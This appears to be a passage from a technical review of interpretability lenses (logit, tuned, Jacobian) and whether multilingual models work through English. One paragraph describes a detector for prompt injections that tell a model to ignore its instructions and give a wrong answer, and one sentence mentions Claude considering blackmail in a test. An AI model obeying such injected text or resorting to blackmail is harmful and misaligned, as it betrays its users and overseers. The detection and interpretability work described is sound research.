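The best-studied logit-lens finding is about which language a multilingual model works in. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then asks for the translation of "fleur". They chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents so that they could compare the probability of the correct Chinese word, "花", with that of "flower" at each layer.

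Neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter model, English dominated in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese in layers 71 to 80. The same order appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

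It would be natural to conclude that Llama 2 translates into English, thinks, and translates back. Wendler and colleagues rejected that account after measuring how much of each activation the unembedding can detect. Their measure, token energy, is

E(h)² = (mean of cos²(w_i, h) over tokens i) / (mean of cos²(w_i, w_j) over pairs of tokens)

where w_i is token i's row of W_U. A value of 1 means that the activation lies as close to the token rows as a typical row does. In the 70B model E stayed near 0.2 until about layer 70, then rose to 0.3. Most of the activation therefore pointed in directions with little bearing on the immediate prediction, even while the lens confidently returned English words. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that those concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

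A two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Let the first coordinate represent the concept of a flower and the second the output language, and ignore normalization. Suppose the row for "flower" is (9, −2) and the row for "花" is (5, 6). An activation of (1, 0) specifies the concept but no language, yet "flower" scores 9 and "花" scores 5, so the odds are about 55 to 1 for English. If later layers change the activation to (1, 1), the scores become 7 and 11, and the odds are about 55 to 1 for Chinese. The lens would show a switch from English to Chinese, although the activation never contained anything specifically English.

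Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with two other ways of reading the same activations. One was the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, and the other was a statistical model that represents each language as a cloud of activations. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave more probability to English than either alternative did. The gap between the logit lens and the statistical model was widest between 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the language model's layers. It was large for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1 and small for Apertus, which is more multilingual.

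The alternatives aren't necessarily right either. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which here isn't English, and Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it could erase the intermediate signal they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the clouds to activations from text in each language, so the clouds favour the language of the prompt. Comparing the readouts can't show which is right, because there is no independent record of the model's "true" internal language.

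### Patching the language and the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) moved from reading activations to changing them. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one asking it to translate "book" from German to Italian and the other asking it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

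| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Patching the last token's activation between layers 12 and 16 changes the output language but not the concept. The activation must therefore encode the output language before it encodes the word to translate. In the same model, when the logit lens shows "flower" in the second half of the layers, the activation already contains the instruction to answer in Chinese, but the lens doesn't show it.

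In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues tested whether languages share a representation of each concept. They averaged activations for one word from five translation prompts with different input and output languages, and inserted the average at the last token of the French word to be translated. The average made the correct Chinese word more likely than an activation from a single prompt did. If the languages' representations were incompatible, averaging them should have garbled the concept. Averaging over prompts that kept the same two languages did not bring this improvement. The benefit of averaging across languages also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

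This is good evidence for a shared representation, but it doesn't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If the model converted every language into something English-like, the five activations would also agree, and averaging them would also help.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the English-centred interpretation. They had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit-lens readouts. In Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in the more multilingual Aya 23 35B. Nouns and verbs passed through English more often than grammatical words. Some of these matches may be accidental, because there were many layers to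 search.

Their steering experiment is stronger evidence because it changes what the model writes. Schut and colleagues used sentences in different languages to build vectors for topics such as animals, added the vectors to the activations, and counted how often the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors built from English generally worked better than vectors built from the output language, even when the output wasn't English. A representation equally close to all languages shouldn't produce that difference. But English vectors might work better because a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more precisely, so the result doesn't show that the model first selects an English word.

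### An early signal for English

More recent patching experiments distinguish English as an output language from English as a format for concepts. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also copied in activations from good translations of unrelated texts.

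In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, patches from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. Activations from an unrelated text worked just as well as matching ones, so these patches transferred the language but not the content. Content transferred at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions that the model had got wrong, patching from a correct run in another language gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. With patches from unrelated questions, accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

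Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, with English first and content one layer later. In Gemma, targets other than English switched much less often than English did, mostly at layers 22 to 24. Swedish replaced the closely related Norwegian Nynorsk in at most 12 per cent of outputs. Logit-lens readings supported the sequence of layers found by the interventions.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default, but their patches came from prompts for English output. The switch therefore shows that the activation can already specify English at layer 16, but not that a prompt for Chinese output also carries an English signal there. The order in which language and concept appear also varies. In Llama 2, the switch to Italian came before the concept, while Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the concept entered before the language.

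Together, the experiments suggest that the model uses concepts represented near English words rather than literally thinking in English. Patching shows that the output language and the concept can change independently, and that several languages share a representation of the concept. The steering results suggest that this representation is closer to English than to other languages, as the lens correctly indicated. The lens doesn't show that the word "flower" is a step in the computation. To test that, one could remove only the part of a middle-layer activation that favours English words over their equivalents in other languages, then check whether French-to-Chinese translation gets worse. It should if the model depends on English words, but not if the shared representation is merely close to them.

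## Learning a correction for each layer with the tuned lens

The logit lens leaves out whatever the later layers add to every input, and it decodes early layers as if they used the last layer's coordinates. A little training can address both problems. In the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues fit a separate map for each layer and apply it to the intermediate activation before the model's own unembedding. The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does, but its maps are trained only for prediction, so its causal faithfulness needs a separate test.

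### The formula and the training target

The map is affine, which means that it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ is d × d and the vector b_ℓ has length d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the later updates, so it can supply corrections that the model makes on every input. The matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into the ones the unembedding uses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, layer 20 represents Rome as (1, 0), but the unembedding row for "Rome" is (0, 1). A matrix that rotates vectors by ninety degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the tuned lens then ranks "Rome" first.

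Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize

E[ KL( model's final distribution ‖ lens distribution ) ]

over a large sample of text. The target is the model's own distribution and not the token that actually came next, because a probe trained on the text could learn things the model doesn't know. After "model with 175", for example, GPT-2 predicts a comma where the text has "billion". A lens trained on the text would score better if it found some trace of "billion" in the activations, and its user would then credit the model with a prediction the model never makes.

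Training the maps takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues start each map at the identity and train it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. A full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For the largest GPT-2, each map has about 2.6 million parameters, whereas a new unembedding would have 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that these unembeddings needed much more training and often gave worse predictions.

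### Better predictions and some false coherence

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was much less biased towards particular tokens. It also gave sensible readouts in the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable.

A map trained for one layer usually works nearly as well on neighbouring layers. In Pythia 12B, the loss from using a map on the wrong layer was greater when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), which supports the idea that the coordinates drift gradually. Maps also transfer to fine-tuned versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher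 than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations it was not significantly higher.

However, a trained map can make meaningless vectors look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues projected weights of Pythia 125M into the vocabulary and scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were. For the vectors that the MLPs write to the residual stream, the average score was 0.080 with the logit lens and 0.163 with the tuned lens. When they shuffled the entries of the weights at random, the scores were 0.069 and 0.153. Real weights scored about 0.01 higher than shuffled ones with either lens, so the apparent improvement came almost entirely from the map. When a tuned lens returns a coherent list of words, it is worth comparing that list with what the same lens returns for a shuffled vector.

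### Finding the directions the lens relies on

To test whether the model relies on the same directions as the lens, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. It resembles PCA, but it ranks directions by their influence on the lens's output instead of by variance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the activations of one layer for 131,072 tokens of text.
2. Search for the unit vector v₁ whose erasure changes the lens's output the most.
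3. Search for v₂ in the same way among the vectors at right angles to v₁, then for v₃ at right angles to both, and so on.
4. Sort the vectors by influence, because an imperfect search sometimes finds a stronger direction after a weaker one.
5. Run the model on a sample of text, erase each vector in turn from that layer's activations at every position, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the model's output changes.

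At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens correlated strongly with its influence on the model (Spearman's ρ = 0.89). No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. A lens that relied on spurious correlations should have produced such directions, so their absence is evidence in favour of the tuned lens.

The evidence is weaker for directions that have little effect on the lens. The search looks for directions that change the lens's output, so a direction that only the model uses need not rank near the top. Erasing the vectors at the bottom of the list still affected the model by at least the 0.002 bits mentioned earlier, even where the lens's output hardly changed. One likely reason is that erasing a vector at every position also changes what later attention heads read from earlier tokens. The lens is applied to one position at a time, so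 its output can't reflect that change. A large influence on the lens is therefore good evidence that a direction matters to the model, but a direction with little influence on the lens may still matter.

Variance may also have raised the correlation, because mean ablation makes larger changes along high-variance directions and so tends to move both outputs more. The layer matters too: layer 18 is about three quarters of the way through the model, so the lens has few layers to replace.

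The second test measured stimulus-response alignment, which is how similarly an intervention changes the lens's output and the model's output. At each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions for each lens and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another input chosen at random. Alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Because each lens had its own ten directions, some of the tuned lens's advantage may come from a better choice of directions rather than a better readout.

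Both causal tests used models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so their results may not generalize to larger models, although the lens's predictions held up on a model with 20 billion.

### Using the lens to edit a model

Belrose and colleagues also used both lenses to choose what to change in a model, OPT-125M. They used each lens to project the vectors its MLPs can output onto the vocabulary, rated the top 30 tokens of each vector with an automatic toxicity classifier, and switched off the vectors rated most toxic. They then counted how many of the model's completions the classifier labelled toxic.

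| Vectors switched off | Toxic completions, logit lens | Toxic completions, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 47% | 45% |
| 10 | 45% | 42% |
| 20 | 43% | 39% |

The tuned lens was better at every setting, and the model's ability to predict text hardly changed. The test is demanding because it measures whole completions, not just the next token. But the edit did not work on the other four models (Pythia 125M, Pythia 350M, GPT-2 medium and GPT-Neo 125M), where toxicity fell by at most about two percentage points. If the projection had identified the vectors responsible for toxic text, the edit should have worked on more than one of the five models.

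### Keeping the model's own MLPs in the lens

The tuned lens is trained to predict what later layers will add. In the earlier example, an activation represents only an ancient monument. Suppose that the model's final output gives "Rome" a probability of 1 for 60 per cent of the prompts that produce this activation, and gives "Athens" a probability of 1 for the other 40 per cent. The lens then minimises its average KL divergence by assigning 60 per cent to "Rome" and 40 per cent to "Athens", whether or not the model uses the monument information. If an experimenter erases that information, the lens can no longer make this prediction, but the model may still retrieve the city from the position of "Colosseum".

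Li and Janson designed the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, which leaves less room for guesswork. It applies their optimal ablation method, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. At layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the lens takes the last token's activation and runs it through the remaining 28 layers, keeping the MLPs intact but replacing each attention layer's output at that position with a constant vector. Gradient descent adjusts all 28 constants together to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's.

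Because the constants are the same for every prompt, nothing specific to the prompt can reach the last token from other positions after layer 20. Any step from "monument" to "Rome" has to come from the model's own MLPs. The lens also fits only 28 × 1,600 = 44,800 parameters at this layer, compared with about 2.6 million for the tuned lens.

Even so, it predicts better than the tuned lens. On GPT-2 XL, its prediction loss falls below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss doesn't get that low even at the last layer. Apparently, no linear map can reproduce what the later MLPs do to an activation.

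Li and Janson then compared the two lenses on magnitude correlation, which checks whether the same interventions have large effects on the lens and the model, and on the alignment measure. The OCA lens scored significantly better on both at every layer. They plot the margins as curves and quote no average. The advantage held for five kinds of intervention:

- pushing the activation in a random direction
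- pushing it along one of the lens's main directions
- erasing a random direction
- erasing one of the lens's main directions
- replacing its components along 100 of the main directions with those from another input.

The first two are informative because Li and Janson drew the random directions to match the variance of real activations and scaled the pushes so that the model's output changed by a similar amount on average. The comparison therefore doesn't depend only on mean ablation or on directions chosen through a lens.

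They found that Belrose and colleagues' search for directions took a lot of compute and was unstable, so they used an approximation. For the tuned lens, they took the singular value decomposition of A_ℓ Σ^½, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This finds the directions along which ordinary variation in the activations moves the translated vector furthest. This criterion is rougher than influence on the lens's output because it leaves out the unembedding.

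The OCA lens probably has an advantage because it contains about half of the computation it is supposed to summarize. When an experimenter alters the activation, the lens and the model pass the change through the same MLPs, so their outputs should change in similar ways. The remaining mismatch comes from attention, because the altered activation can change which positions later layers attend to, while the lens keeps the contribution of attention in those layers fixed.

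This makes the OCA lens a better summary of the model but a less convenient source of directions. A tuned lens assigns each token one direction, the token's row of W_U A_ℓ. In the OCA lens, the effect of moving along a direction depends on the rest of the activation because the MLPs are nonlinear. Li and Janson had to fit a linear map to their lens to extract directions from it. The result therefore supports keeping more of the model's computation in the lens rather than projecting activations into logit space more directly.

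The extra computation can also make the readout more useful. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL classification tasks preceded by false examples. These examples lead the model to give wrong answers, but an intermediate layer may not yet show them. On a task that assigns Wikipedia articles to topics, the tuned lens at its best layer was 19.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's output, and the OCA lens at its best layer was 28.8 points more accurate. The OCA lens improved accuracy more than the tuned lens did on 11 of 15 datasets with false examples.

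### The best predictor gives weaker interventions

The most direct recent test, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares the tuned lens, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in Anthropic's Claude models. It uses prompts that require an unstated intermediate word, such as the name of a country on the way to its currency. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. But on questions with several steps, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction. Swapping two intermediate words along the Jacobian lens's directions also produced the answer expected from the swap substantially more often than using the other lenses' directions, in models of three sizes.

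The test is somewhat unfavourable to the tuned lens, which tends to show the answer early and was never trained to find intermediate words. Its directions for the answer might do better. But someone who wants to intervene on a step in the model's reasoning needs the kind of direction the test examined.

The formula helps explain why the tuned lens's better predictions did not give it better directions. Leaving normalization aside, its logits are

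W_U A_ℓ h_ℓ + W_U b_ℓ

The second term is the same for every input. It can improve the predictions, for instance by raising the logits of common words, but only the first term supplies directions to erase or swap. In the first third of the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, which come directly from the unembedding. Removing b_ℓ made the two lenses' readouts almost identical, so the tuned lens predicted better in those layers because it added a constant.

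Barez and colleagues call decoding with the tuned lens inherently correlational. That is true of the training objective, but the Pythia experiments show that a lens trained this way can still rely mostly on directions that matter to the model. The birth-year probes also showed that predicting the output is a different goal from identifying what drives it. Emneby and colleagues tuned those probes using the results of interventions. The same could be done for a tuned lens, for example by choosing the length of training or the penalty on large weights based on stimulus-response alignment.

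The choice of lens makes little difference for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open model can be used to explain a closed one, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign that the change affected its results much. The check was exploratory. Each lens was trained only once, and the study compared readouts without intervening on the models.

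Other applications need only a readout that carries information. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, in which text hidden in a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions and, in this case, print a wrong answer. Their detector recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer of Pythia 12B, learned the usual pattern for normal prompts, and flagged outliers. On BoolQ, a reading task, the detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens, separating attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly, and 0.61 with the logit lens, where guessing would score 0.5. The tuned lens detector was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks, but so was a simpler detector that used no lens and measured how far the middle layer's activations lay from their normal range.

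## Using the model's own sensitivity with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how the final residual stream responds to a small change in the activation, averaged over ordinary text, and uses this average derivative as its map. The tuned lens instead learns its maps from the model's outputs, so it can use anything in an activation that helps to predict them.

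### From a derivative to a readout

A Jacobian is the matrix of a function's partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Here the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input approximates the resulting change in the output.

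In the earlier two-dimensional example, layer 20 represents Rome as (1, 0), while the unembedding row for "Rome" is (0, 1). Suppose later layers move the first coordinate into the second, so that (x, y) becomes (0, x + y). The Jacobian of that step has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so "Rome" ranks first without the lens being trained on the model's predictions.

A real model's Jacobian varies with the prompt and the positions, because attention and MLPs are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

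J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the training data. This gives one d × d matrix per layer. The readout replaces all later layers with that matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* confirmed with an independent implementation that the two outputs then match exactly.

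The lens used in practice differs slightly from the formula. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop the derivative one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues' code also sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each text, where activations have unusual statistics. The sum gives every pair of positions equal weight, and normalization removes its larger scale.

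Fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per text. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten texts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses, and adding more texts improved it modestly. After fitting, each reading requires one matrix product.

The lens also assigns every token a direction at every layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact score of a token w:

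logit of w = (J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w) · h_ℓ / r

Here u_w is the token's row of W_U, Γ is the diagonal matrix of learned constants in the final normalization, and r is the root mean square of J_ℓ h_ℓ. The divisor r is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If Γ is absorbed into W_U, the token directions are the rows of W_U J_ℓ.

In the example, the Jacobian lens changes the direction for "Rome" from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which changes the effect of erasing it. Erasing the logit lens's direction (0, 1) from the activation (1, 0) leaves the activation unchanged, so the model still answers "Rome". Erasing (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which the later layers turn into (0, 0), so the score for "Rome" falls to zero.

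### What the average keeps and what it loses

On a single prompt, a small push towards "Italy" makes whatever word the prompt calls for more likely, which might be "euro" after a question about currency or "Italian" after a question about language. Averaging over many texts dilutes these specific effects and keeps the ones that recur. Gurnee and colleagues interpret what remains as the model's general disposition to say "Italy", now or later.

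Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what a direction needs in order to survive the averaging. For a unit vector v, the strength of the averaged response is

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the model's response to a small push along v. ρ_τ is the share that remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a push along v always moves the final residual stream by 10 units, but in opposite directions in two equally common contexts. Then a is 10 and ρ_c is 0, so the lens gives v no weight even though v affects every output.

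The strongest Jacobian lens directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors in four open models. Ostrow and colleagues also warn that the average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and they show that its singular values don't match those of individual Jacobians in the same models. The lens's causal derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that its directions work on a particular prompt.

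Including later positions helps the lens find information that the model stores for future use. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside reviewer at Anthropic's request, gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, where the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan" even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A derivative restricted to the same position mostly measures the effect on the next word, whereas one that includes later positions also measures the effect at the point where the model outputs "basketball".

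The reviewer concludes from Anthropic's comparisons that Jacobian lenses restricted to the same position are only mildly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediate words. Later positions mattered less in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate word appeared in the top ten. The average count was 18.7 with the full lens, 17.1 with only same-position derivatives and 15.0 with only later-position derivatives.

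### Swapping two words

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the activation's coordinates along two token directions. Let v_s be the direction for the word to remove and v_t the direction for its replacement, and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The swap is

c = V⁺ h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It finds the two coefficients that bring a combination of v_s and v_t as close as possible to h, and σ exchanges them.

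Dot products would give misleading coordinates because token directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 2). The dot products are 5.6 and 4.0, which makes both words look strongly present. The pseudoinverse gives 5 and 1, because most of the dot product for "ant" comes from its overlap with "spider". Swapping these coordinates changes the activation to (4, 4, 2), leaving the third component unchanged because its axis is orthogonal to both directions.

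Given a prompt for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model outputs "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changes the output to "6". Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the swap became the top token in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

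In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate words took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained part of the direction for "8", swapping it could change the answer directly, without passing through the step that looks up the number of legs, and both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

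A harder test used one swap for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such relations, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Failures were concentrated where the original word had only a weak reading before the swap, so a user can check the strength of that reading to judge whether a swap is likely to work.

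A strong readout of a word still doesn't show that the model needs that word for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another. Changing "Spanish" to "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in both kinds of task.

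Another swap tests whether multilingual models work through English words. Given a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the model answers "大" (big), and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing their directions with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to "长" (long). This is stronger evidence than a readout because the English directions affected a Chinese answer. However, the outside reviewer expects the directions for an English word and its translation to overlap substantially. If they do, the swap also changed the reading for the Chinese word, and the result doesn't show that the model went through English.

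### Three lenses on the same questions

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate word in advance. The sets covered multihop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyming poetry and typos. The intermediate word was always a single token, absent from the prompt and different from the predicted next token.

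The first test measured how well each lens recovers that word. A lens recovers the word at k if the word is among its top k tokens in at least one layer, at one chosen position per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the recovery rate against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop questions and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. On those two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict the next token did little to make it show anything else.

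Counting a hit in any layer favours the logit lens. As the reviewer points out, an intermediate word probably remains in the activation until the late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the logit lens can get full credit for a word it misses in all the earlier layers. The scores may understate the Jacobian lens's advantage for someone who needs to know which layer the word first appears in.

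The second test was the erasure experiment from the previous section, in which erasing the Jacobian lens's directions produced about twice the KL divergence of erasing the others on multihop questions. The paper describes the erasure inconsistently, as applied at the readout position in the text but at all positions (except the target position in poetry) in the figure's caption.

The doubling also doesn't show that the model is twice as sensitive to these directions. Erasing a direction moves the activation by the size of the activation's component along that direction, and the experiment doesn't hold this distance fixed. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, a component 1.4 times as large would be enough to double the divergence.

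In the third test, the coordinate swap, the Jacobian lens's directions also did better in all three models. A larger disturbance alone can't easily explain this, because the model had to give one specific answer. The swap result is the best evidence in the comparison that the Jacobian lens's directions are more causally faithful.

Predicting the model's next token gave nearly the opposite ranking, with the Jacobian lens behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

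| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering intermediate words | second | third | first |
| Output change after erasing the word's direction (multihop) | about half the Jacobian lens's | about half the Jacobian lens's | largest |
| Swaps that give the implied answer | fewer | fewer | most |
| Predicting the next token, in most layers | second | first | third |

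Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor predictions as an advantage because they designed the lens to show intermediate content rather than the eventual output. That is reasonable for this purpose, but agreement with the output can't serve as a check on a Jacobian lens, since a badly fitted one would also predict the output poorly. It is more useful to check whether the lens recovers known intermediate words and whether swaps succeed.

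### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

One multihop prompt in the comparison requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below about 58 per cent of the model's depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent onwards. Intermediate words such as "Mars" also appear in its readouts in some layers, but they rank below its predictions of the output.

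The tuned lens shows the answer early because its training rewards any reliable guess about the output. The monument example from the previous section shows how this differs from a derivative. Let m be 1 if the activation represents an ancient monument and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the model finally answers "Rome" and 0 otherwise. Suppose that y is 1 in 60 per cent of the cases where m is 1 and never when m is 0. A linear fit that predicts y from m then has a slope of 0.6, so the fitted map would show some "Rome" in the activation. But if attention brings in the city from another position regardless of m, changing m has no effect on y, and the derivative is 0.

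This difference qualifies a result from Yan and colleagues, who prove that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best linear fit. If that held for language models, a Jacobian lens would be equivalent to a regression. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries much larger than the rest. The theorem also assumes that the output depends only on the activation in question. In the monument example, the output depends on another position too, so the slope and the average derivative could differ even if the activations were Gaussian.

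The tuned lens's lead in early layers has a simpler cause, the constant b_ℓ discussed in the previous section. This constant is the same for every prompt, so the better score doesn't come from additional information in the activation.

The choice between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens matters most in the middle of the model. In the first third, the Jacobian lens's directions are nearly orthogonal to those of the other two lenses. Over roughly the next 20 per cent of the depth, their average cosine similarity with the logit lens's directions rises from near zero to about 0.7. The two lenses' top tokens still rarely agree there, and this is where the Jacobian lens most often finds words that the logit lens misses. Their readouts become more alike between about 62 and 92 per cent of the depth, and in the last few layers all three lenses show the predicted next token.

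### Concepts and layers that the lens reads poorly

The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. When Claude considered blackmail in one test, the readout contained "black", the first piece of the word. Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. To build each template, they collected passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear, averaged the activations at the stopping point, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping the directions for the first pieces of their names did not. But the templates are based on correlations, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method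 shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

In the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. The activations there may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain something that the lens fails to read. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open. Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B support the second explanation, since the error of the linear approximation was largest in the layers furthest from the output. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors in the backward pass and reads earlier layers more cleanly.

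Another refinement, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian separately within eight groups of similar activations and then combines the results. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that its developers fit the group weights so that the lens recovers known intermediate words. This improves the readouts but makes the lens less independent of the kind of task used to test it than the original lens was.

Derivatives also describe the effects of small changes, whereas erasing or swapping a concept can be a large change. Suppose a concept raises a logit by 1 per unit of strength up to a strength of 3 and has no further effect. If the concept normally has a strength of 10, the derivative is 0, although removing the concept would lower the logit by 3. A lens built from derivatives at such points would miss a direction that the answer depends on.

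The outside reviewer expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for readouts, even when the lens finds roughly the right direction. Erasing an inexact direction leaves part of the concept in place, and pushing harder along it to compensate also increases the error. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

Anthropic's researchers designed the lens, wrote the test prompts and ran the comparison on the company's own models, whose weights are not public. They also tried several versions of the lens on the same prompts, so they had some room to choose a favourable one. But they released the prompts and an implementation of the lens, so other researchers can repeat the comparison on open models.

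## What later tests of the Jacobian lens found

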